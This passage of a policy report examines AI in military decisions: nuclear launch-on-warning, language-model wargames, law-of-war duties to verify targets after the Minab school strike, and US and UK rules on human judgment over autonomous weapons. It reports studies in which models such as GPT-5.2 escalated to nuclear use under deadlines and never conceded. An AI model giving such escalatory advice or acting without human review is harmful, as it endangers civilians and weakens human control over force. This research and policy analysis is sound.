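AI could take away the comparison that showed the earlier alarms were false. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the faulty screen of 1980 had instead been an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. If NORAD didn't know how the program had reached its conclusion, phoning NORAD might have settled nothing. Designers could also use AI to alert officers when one sensor disagrees with the rest, but that would help only if officers could still see each sensor's data.

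Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. Automation bias would add to the danger. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* presents a more hopeful view, in which AI mainly helps people think differently about escalation and risk. Both articles place AI's main influence before the launch decision, a stage the Biden-Xi statement doesn't cover.

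### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options. Payne scored the choices on a scale where 450 marks the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat of strategic nuclear strikes and 1,000 all-out nuclear war.

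Twelve of the 21 games had a stated deadline. GPT-5.2's median peak score per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. The model reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75%. Claude's median was about 850 in both conditions, but its win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one.

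No model offered a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the simulation's random accidents twice turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had acted with restraint for 18 turns before choosing a large nuclear campaign on the last turn.

The deadline limited the number of turns but did not reduce the models' time to think. A model that was losing on the last turn had little to gain from further restraint. The result is therefore better evidence about the incentive to act before a final loss than about hurried thinking. Launch on warning creates a similar incentive, because a leader who waits may lose the missiles.

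Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The samples were also small. Against other models, GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline and eight with one. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such models already advise human strategists.

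Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use in a larger test, which gave eight models several versions of 151 scenarios, five times each. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers about escalation, though the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. In Payne's games, a crisis built up over many turns, while each of Jensen's scenarios required a single decision.

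The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A leader who saw only one run would not know this. Staff could repeat the question and show the leader the full range of answers, although a model can also give the same bad advice every time.

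Wording also affected the models' choices. When the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options 4.2 percentage points more often and DeepSeek 8.3 points more. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that in a game where only the language changed, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states led by AI, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why models escalate.

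Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues measured how a model's advice would change a human leader's decision.

### Removing the deadline

Faster analysis could give a president a few more minutes, but critics of launch on warning would rather remove the need to decide before the warheads land. A government could drop launch on warning from its war plans, or change its land-based missiles so that preparing them for launch takes hours. It could also retire them and rely on submarines, which carry about half of America's deployed strategic warheads. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, was a leading advocate of retiring them. Under any of these options, a president could wait to see whether anything exploded, and a false alarm would pass without a launch.

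Supporters of the current posture reply that the ability to fire quickly helps prevent an attack. An enemy who expected the United States to wait might plan to destroy its 400 missile silos and 45 launch control centres, and perhaps kill its leaders, before anyone could order retaliation. Taking missiles off alert could also create a new danger, because putting them back on alert in a crisis might look like preparation for an attack.

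In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy disputes the claim that the missiles are on a "hair trigger", citing a Senate report on the false alarms. The record partly supports Huessy, since nobody ordered a launch in 1979 or 1980. But those alarms did not occur during a severe crisis, and working sensors contradicted the screens within minutes.

A country can wait to confirm an attack before retaliating only if someone with the authority to retaliate would survive, along with the means to send the order. The Soviet Union addressed this problem with a system called Perimeter. If Moscow's leaders were out of contact and sensors detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. This reduced the pressure to fire on a warning, but it could leave the final decision to officers who knew very little about what had happened.

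The two sides disagree mainly about how much has to survive to deter an attack. If the submarines are enough, the United States gains little from being able to fire its silo missiles within minutes. If an enemy might hope to win by destroying the silos and the leadership, the option has some value, but it adds some risk to every false alarm. Survivable command posts and reliable links to submarines would help in either case because a president could wait for better evidence.

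## What the law of war requires when time or facts are short

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has no separate rules for hurried decisions. A ship's crew with 40 seconds and a planning staff with six months owe civilians the same duties, but what those duties require in practice depends on the time and information each has.

Three rules matter most here. Distinction allows forces to attack only fighters, civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions requires forces to take steps to apply the other two correctly. A planner who believes a school is an empty barracks will expect no civilian deaths, and the attack will look proportionate. Just Security argues that one must then ask whether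 the planner took adequate precautions before making that estimate.

### The treaty and the states it binds

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Under its Article 57, those who plan or order an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and must cancel or suspend the attack if "it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Queguiner, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, treats Article 57 as a primary source for an attacker's precautions, but not a complete list of them.

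More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, contains many of the same rules and applies to all three. Bill Boothby, a former deputy head of the Royal Air Force's legal service, considers the Protocol's main targeting rules binding on all three states (Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*). The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions but has disputed some of the Protocol's wording, especially on cases of doubt.

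### When nobody is sure who is there

Under Article 50, if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian." Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. If there is doubt about whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, forces must presume that it is not.

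The Protocol doesn't define how much doubt is enough. Britain declared that it would apply Article 50 only where substantial doubt remained after commanders had assessed their information, and that the rule did not override their duty to protect their own troops. Even a well-calibrated confidence score can't establish whether there is too much doubt, because no treaty article specifies an acceptable percentage.

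Until July 2023, the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It now says that commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is closer to the Protocol but not identical. If an officer has some evidence that fighters are using a house but still has doubts, the Protocol requires the officer to presume that the house is civilian, while under the US wording the officer could argue that the evidence rebuts the presumption.

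Either presumption helps only if someone questions whether the target is military. In Minab, the target record listed the school as part of a naval base, so an officer who trusted the record had no doubt to resolve. The duty to verify should have produced that doubt. An alert that the intelligence was old, of the kind CNN's sources described, would also have been a reason to ask whether the building was still military.

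### What is feasible in a hurry

Many states define "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. Algeria declared that the word refers to the "information and means available at the time", according to a text in the treaty database of WIPO, a UN agency. An army therefore doesn't break the law by lacking satellites, but it may do so if it has them and doesn't use them.

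The same duty leads to very different checks:

| Situation | Time available | Checks that are usually feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | Seconds | Speed, height, course and any transponder code |
| Mobile launcher about to leave | Minutes | A second sensor, a call to a nearby unit, a look for people around it |
| Fixed building in a planned attack | Days or months | New images, public maps, other agencies' records, observation at different hours |

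Lack of time reduces the checks a person must make, but it doesn't make a civilian a lawful target. A soldier who has no time to identify someone running towards a gate must still judge from what is visible whether that person is attacking. If nothing suggests an attack and waiting carries little danger, the soldier must hold fire.

### Urgency of a force's own making

Lack of time is a weaker excuse when the force itself caused it. No treaty article expressly makes this distinction, but it follows from the duty in Article 57 to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and from the fact that the article covers planning as well as firing. Unlike a crew under missile attack, a commander who orders 400 strikes a day, knowing that the staff can properly check only 200, has chosen to leave too little time for checks. That choice is part of planning the attacks, so the commander has to justify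 it too.

The commander may have a good justification for acting quickly, because a quick strike can destroy missiles before the enemy launches them, and military considerations count in judging what is feasible. But the benefit has to come from striking the particular target quickly, which is harder to show for a building than for a mobile launcher. Boothby notes that the war with Iran followed a long military build-up, which gave planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose the first day's targets carefully.

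A force can also cause its own shortage of people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials described an unreleased Pentagon review. The review listed staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI among the causes of the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old satellite images. Although the law doesn't set a minimum number of analysts, a government that dismisses the people who check for civilians and then starts a war at a time of its choosing would struggle to argue that checking was not feasible.

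### The Rendulic rule

In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic, retreating through northern Norway, ordered his troops to evacuate the population and destroy houses and anything else that might help the Soviet army. He expected the Soviets to pursue him in force, but they did not. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that, with hindsight, military necessity had not required the destruction. It still acquitted him on that charge because it had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.

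Under the Rendulic rule, a court can't convict an officer for failing to know something that emerged only after the strike. But the rule is for assessing decisions afterwards, and a planner who treats it as advice may conclude that knowing less is safer. Nasu (2025), a legal scholar, distinguishes between how forces apply targeting law during operations, through training and supervision under responsible command, and how judges apply it to a decision already made. According to Boothby, attackers must collect as much relevant information as possible beforehand, and investigators must then judge them on what was available.

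Lawyers disagree about who must have had the information available to them. In Minab, an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the official target database. On a narrow reading, only information that reached the planners counts. This reading is somewhat persuasive because a large military holds millions of records, and after a disaster it is easy to pick out the one that mattered. It would be unjust to imprison an officer for not reading a note they had no reason to know existed.

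On a broader reading, information is available if the force could reasonably have found it. Britain's declaration on the Protocol supports this reading, since it refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to commanders. So does the test a UN war crimes tribunal used in 2003 in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. The judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in his position would have concluded from reasonable use of the information available. Without such a standard, a state would gain a legal advantage by keeping its databases separate.

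Neither reading covers all the information a force holds. A note that an analyst could find by searching for the target's coordinates is reasonably available to a staff with weeks to plan, but a note that would take a week of requests between agencies to find is not reasonably available to a crew with five minutes. The narrow reading suits the trial of an individual, and the broader one suits a claim against a state, because the state employed both the analyst and the planners.

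### An honest mistake, or a failure to verify?

President Trump defended the Minab strike in June by saying that "nobody did that on purpose" and that mistakes happen. A legal defence is more demanding. As Just Security explains, the United States considers an attack lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. Someone defending the strike could argue that the planners relied on the agency responsible for target data, that the building had once been military, and that nobody had told them it was now a school.

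The UN's fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible" to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Amnesty International (2026) and Human Rights Watch reached the same conclusion in March. Human Rights Watch's Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the US inquiry's findings showed a violation that was more than "a blameless mistake", even if nobody had deliberately targeted a school.

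These positions are closer than they sound, because the American test also requires the belief to be reasonable, so the dispute is mostly about whether it was reasonable to rely on the record. On the public evidence, it was not. The target was fixed, planners had months, and ordinary satellite images showed a school. According to Just Security, using data that was years out of date is hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. Legal review would not have corrected the error, because a military lawyer who received the same label would have approved the same target. The Pentagon's records could still change this conclusion, for example if they show that someone compared new images and had a good reason for not recognising the school.

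The legal analyses differ over whether an honest mistake also breaks the rule of distinction. Just Security treats the rule as objective, so an attack on a building that is in fact civilian violates it on its face. Under the American reading, a reasonable mistake does not violate the rule. This disagreement matters little if the planners did not verify the target adequately, because the failure to verify is itself a violation.

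The separate duty to cancel an attack depends on what officers could see and do after the first missile hit. Just Security reports that after that hit, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and that the second missile struck that room. If officers saw children before the later missiles arrived and could still divert the missiles, they had to do so. If the missiles were flying to preset coordinates and nobody was watching, nothing could "become apparent" to anyone, and investigators would have to ask whether it was careful enough to plan three strikes without checking the target between them. Boothby also wants investigators to establish whether the weapon had a camera and an operator who could have steered it away.

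Iran also had duties. Article 58 requires a state to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks, and Boothby considers it a clear breach to put a school so close to a base. But under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its duty to take precautions.

An editor's introduction to Boothby's article makes a different defence, based on the whole campaign. As evidence of great care, it cites a CSIS count of more than 15,000 targets struck by late March, against about 1,400 reported Iranian deaths. But the duty to verify applies to each attack, so a low average number of deaths per target would not make a careless strike lawful, though it may show that the system usually works.

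### State responsibility and criminal guilt

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime, because criminal guilt requires proof of what a particular person did, knew and intended. The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including mistakes made across several offices, and may owe compensation.

After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal opposed prosecuting the aircrew or senior leaders, because others had given them the wrong target. The committee also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. By the time it reported in 2000, the United States had agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families, without accepting legal liability.

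The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilian objects. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. Just Security argues that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of this standard if nobody involved knew about the school. Command responsibility doesn't cover such a mistake either, because it holds commanders answerable only for crimes their subordinates committed.

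Some lawyers argue that recklessness, meaning that a person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway, is enough for a war crime. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, writes that the attack may be criminal even if nobody meant to hit a school. International tribunals have accepted recklessness for some crimes of attacking civilians. Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, accepts that a failure to take precautions isn't itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She considers the failure in Minab so plain that the people involved could hardly deny that they at least accepted the risk.

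That goes further than the evidence that was public at the time. An obvious mistake suggests carelessness, but recklessness requires that someone was aware of the danger. The later report that officials bypassed alerts about old intelligence is better evidence of awareness. But a prosecutor would still need to show which official saw the alerts, and that this person understood that an outdated list of naval targets might include a building full of civilians.

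The UN mission found that the attack was indiscriminate. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises this as the result of a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks the mission could have argued its case more fully. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) finds the war crimes analysis unconvincing, although it says the United States certainly committed other war crimes in the conflict. One difficulty with the mission's finding is that an indiscriminate attack usually means one that isn't directed at a specific military objective, such as shells fired blindly into a town, and these missiles hit the building that planners had aimed them at. The mission's supporters can reply that someone who doesn't check what a building is has not really directed the attack at a military objective.

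Military law sets a lower threshold. Article 92 of the US military's criminal code punishes dereliction of duty, even when it is only negligent. Just Security considers it the more realistic basis for a prosecution, because prosecutors would need to prove only that a person had a duty to check or update the data, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to carry it out. But the offence applies to service members, so it would generally not cover a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency.

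All this depends on records that only the attacking state holds. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this law can't give the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. What the planners knew may remain secret for years, even though the deaths and damage can be visible within hours. Boothby and Just Security both say that states have a legal duty to investigate, and both want the findings published.

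### Must a person approve each attack?

No article of the Protocol explicitly requires a person to approve every shot. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a person may decide some time before a weapon fires. The Protocol defines attacks broadly, as acts of violence against the adversary in offence or defence. A captain who switches on an automatic gun during a missile raid could be deciding on one attack that includes many shots.

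The ICRC holds that people, not software, must make legal judgements, such as whether someone is a lawful target or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Staff may use a program's output, but relying on one system alone to decide that an object is a military objective is "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to assess all available information. For software that proposes targets, this comes close to requiring a person to assess each one. Approving a target based only on the software's label would not be enough.

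The US manual also places the legal duties on people, and notes that the law doesn't require a weapon to make legal judgements. But it concludes that commanders can make the necessary judgement when they authorise a weapon's use, if they can reasonably expect it to attack only lawful targets in a given place and period. Nobody then has to approve each target separately.

Both readings require someone to know enough to make the judgement, but they differ on how long an earlier judgement remains valid. A commander can foresee what an automatic gun will encounter during a two-minute missile raid far better than what a drone will encounter while searching a town for six hours. Critics of such weapons add that the duty to cancel an attack has no practical effect if nobody can see the target or stop the weapon. Supporters reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and that the law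 has never banned artillery. This reply is sound for a shell that lands within a minute, but weaker for a drone, because much more can change during a long search.

### Could using the machine become a duty?

Commanders might have a legal duty to use accurate software. Article 57 requires them to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. If an available system identifies targets better than people do, without great military disadvantage, a commander who does not use it may be failing to take a feasible precaution. Lawyers have long debated whether there is a similar duty to use guided bombs. Most reject a general duty but accept that a commander may have to use one when it is available and would spare civilians.

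The argument is strongest for software that adds a check. According to Semafor's sources, reviewers could have asked for a program to compare satellite pictures before the strike on Minab. If the program was available and would have taken minutes, running it was arguably part of doing "everything feasible". A duty to run the program would not be a reason to remove the reviewer, who could follow up any change it found.

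A duty to let the machine decide alone would require much more evidence. The commander would have to know that the machine alone makes fewer mistakes than a person using it, in that day's conditions and on the specific question being decided. A program that recognises launchers better than any analyst may still be unable to identify the people beside them.

The duty to verify also extends to the tool. An article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog argues that states must take measures to ensure that a decision-support system is accurate and reliable. Bo would treat feeding such a system outdated data as a breach in its own right, if investigators confirmed it, because military planners can choose which data the system uses and have it flag old entries. The officer who approves a strike may then have acted reasonably on what the screen showed, but those who set up the system without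 a check on the age of its data had months to add one.

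## National rules on human approval

The law of war leaves room for disagreement about whether a person must approve each attack, so governments have written their own policies. The most detailed public one is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It applies to everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

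### How the directive classifies weapons

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects its targets:

| Category | Definition | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | In the loop for the choice of target |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable | On the loop |
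| Autonomous | Selects and engages targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it (includes the supervised kind) | On or out of the loop |

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, identify and rank them, choose when to fire and steer the missile, as long as an operator decides what the weapon attacks. A homing missile that locks on after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if its crew uses it in a way that makes it likely to find only the selected target.

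A "specific target group" must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* raises a difficult case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then search for individual tanks. The commander approved an attack on a formation that has since broken up, and the drones might find tanks that never belonged to it.

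The same machine can also fall into different categories, depending on how forces use it. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. Such a drone stays semi-autonomous partly because a rule limits its use. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in ways its approval doesn't cover, but a crew under pressure may find a rule easier to break than a physical limit.

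### Judgment instead of approval

Above all, the directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version required a person to approve every engagement. A captain who checks the airspace around a ship, sets the limits of an automatic gun and switches it on can meet the standard without approving individual shots.

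The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. Vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers both ship guns and torpedoes, but it means an officer can't tell from the text whether 20 seconds is long enough to review a target.

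The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. This limits how long the weapon may search, but the directive doesn't set a minimum time for a person to think.

The requirements on information are similarly general, and no clause sets a maximum age for the facts used to select a target. An operator's screen must be easy for trained people to understand and must show the state of the system. Relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. Before a weapon subject to the full review enters service, senior officials must also confirm that someone will monitor its data for changes that could cause failures.

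### The senior review

Three officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first round and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

In the first round, the officials check the design, including whether it allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. In the second, they check the test results, whether crews are adequately trained, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways. Both rounds include a legal review. A weapon that has passed needs new approvals if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

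The directive does not ban any category of autonomous weapon. Just Security interprets it to mean that US forces do not currently have authority to deploy fully autonomous offensive weapons. But the text only requires such a weapon to pass the review, and the Pentagon seldom discloses which weapons have passed.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes a section of the 2026 defence act that requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to Congress, with its reason and expected duration. Congress can then see when the review has been waived, but only after the decision.

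### The exemption for sudden and saturation attacks

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The exemption that matters most when time is short covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It suits air defence systems such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. The weapon may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so a gun that fired automatically at infantry rushing a gate would need the full review.

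This is the closest the directive comes to a rule for relaxing control when time is short. But it relaxes only the review, not the judgment standard. It also doesn't specify how many seconds make an attack time-critical or how many missiles make it a saturation attack.

The Pentagon dictionary's definition of "materiel" is also broad. It includes aircraft, so the exemption applies equally to an empty drone and a fighter with a pilot inside. An airliner is never a lawful target, but the crew of *Vincennes* thought they were firing at a fighter, which the exemption would have covered.

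Another exemption lets supervised weapons fire on equipment to protect unmanned vehicles and vessels. It does not require the attack to be sudden or large. The case for automatic fire is weaker here because a missile that gets through would destroy a machine without killing a crew.

### When communications fail

The 2012 version explicitly required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not select new targets by itself if its communications failed. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of a failure. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but specifies that this does not mean removing all risk by never attacking.

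Part of the old rule still follows from the definitions. A drone that loses its link and then chooses its own target counts as an autonomous weapon, so it needs approval as one. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within its limits must break off or consult its operator, and if an enemy has jammed the radio, it can only break off.

A weapon that loses its link to the operator may continue if it is still within its limits. A drone flying towards a vehicle that its operator selected before the link failed would comply, even if a civilian had since walked up to the vehicle. A weapon's design also determines whether it counts as operator-supervised, so jamming can cut off the supervisor without changing the category that the weapon's exemption depends on.

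### Software that only gives advice

The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to targeting software such as Maven unless the software is part of a weapon. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, do apply to such software. They require people to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and call for AI that is traceable and reliable, but they don't specify what a reviewer must check.

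The strike on the school in Minab shows how much these rules leave out. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates chosen by people, so it clearly counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Apart from a general duty to act with care and obey the law of war, the directive gave nobody a reason to check how old the target record was. A government could follow every rule on autonomous weapons and still attack the wrong target because its records were out of date.

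### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one. If officials have finished the revision, its changes are not publicly known.

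Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona who fought in Iraq as a Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego objected to the short deadline and to the aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and argued that a rushed update that weakened testing could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces and civilians in countries that host US bases.

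Gallego also argued that a host country might respond to such an accident by closing its bases or airspace to US forces, which would give an enemy a reason to cause one. The enemy could do the United States more harm by tricking a poorly tested weapon into hitting a village near an American base than by shooting the weapon down. In the letter, Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this risk, and whether the group developing its autonomous weapons had any staff working on civilian harm. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, which the existing directive does not cover.

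Supporters of faster fielding worry that weapons will arrive too late, be too few and cost too much. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers and adapt them quickly, so that an enemy spends more on defence than the United States spends on attack.

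Under the directive, a substantial change in expected countermeasures requires a new senior review. In a war fought with jammers and drones, those countermeasures may change every few weeks. A new version of a weapon could stop being useful before three senior officials finish two rounds of approval.

This is a good reason to speed up the review but a weaker reason to test less. The directive already calls for automated testing of software changes wherever feasible, and a waiver is available in an emergency. The Pentagon could shorten the wait for signatures, or let lower officials approve minor variants, without changing the standard of human judgment. Widening the exemptions to cover attacks on people would be a much larger change.

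### Proposals in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. In June 2026 it approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that repeats the standard of appropriate human judgment and would give the senior review a legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the bill became law, a later administration could not abolish either one simply by reissuing the directive.

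The draft also makes the standard more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, see adequate data about it, stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would help investigators reconstruct a mistake like the Patriot shootdowns. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

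The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office to show that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

The House committee's version addresses the gap that matters most for a case like Minab. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including software that develops targets or chooses weapons for them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, who called this a "big change". Clark argued that a human planning staff has built-in checks because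 people with different expertise question each other. A program may weigh the same factors in a way nobody can inspect.

William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight in the same article but warned that Congress might be slow to loosen its limits as the software improved. A law that set fixed error rates would have this problem, but a requirement that each target record include the date of its last check would not become outdated so easily.

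Neither committee's proposal had become law by early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The House published its own text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still disagreed on some points. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones and on autonomy for unmanned vessels. Negotiators often change or drop committee proposals, so the June proposals on human judgment will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass a version that includes them.

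### Britain's Digital Targeting Web

In May 2025, Britain announced the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network of sensors and weapons, and pledged more than £1 billion for it. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* reports that the government promised a first usable version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. Officials want it, by 2030, to sense, decide and strike "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries".

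In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on slides that described the web as "autonomous by default, human by exception". Taken literally, this would leave people on the loop for most steps. As with the unpublished American doctrine, much depends on which steps the phrase covers. If software decides by default that an object is a launcher, or that a gun should fire at it, a person has to notice the exceptions in time, and an outdated record like the one in Minab would not have looked like an exception.

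RUSI thinks the concept is strong but the organisation behind it still has gaps. Its eight main recommendations cover authority, standards, skills, funding, industry, testing and links to allied systems. RUSI advises the ministry to balance assurance with operational pace by approving software in secure, repeated releases. None of the eight recommendations sets a rule for who must approve a strike. RUSI also recommends testing the web at realistic scale, which would be a good opportunity to measure how many planted errors the human reviewers catch.

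British policy on weapons is about as flexible as the American standard. The Ministry of Defence says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, and it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, explains that this involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The paper gives the example of a ship that may have to fire at hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

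Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the phrase "vague to the point of meaninglessness". The policy doesn't list contexts, so the criticism is fair if an officer wants to know how to treat a particular target, but the ship example clearly shows why one level of involvement can't suit every weapon. Drone Wars UK also found that the ministry had contracted 26 companies to develop software for the "decide" part of the British Army's targeting. Software that only identifies and recommends targets may fall outside a rule about systems that also attack them.

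A broader directive, JSP 936, partly covers that gap. The ministry published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* in November 2024, and it applies to AI throughout defence, including software that only gives advice. Each defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks, make responsibility clear and show that a system is reliable for its purpose. These are duties to manage risk, and the people who run the system still decide how long a reviewer gets for each target.

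Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, want mandatory testing and more openness about how British forces use AI. They note that Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030 while relying on American technology. That reliance also affects human control, because a British reviewer can apply British rules only to what the software shows, and an American company may determine much of that.

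### NATO, China and Israel

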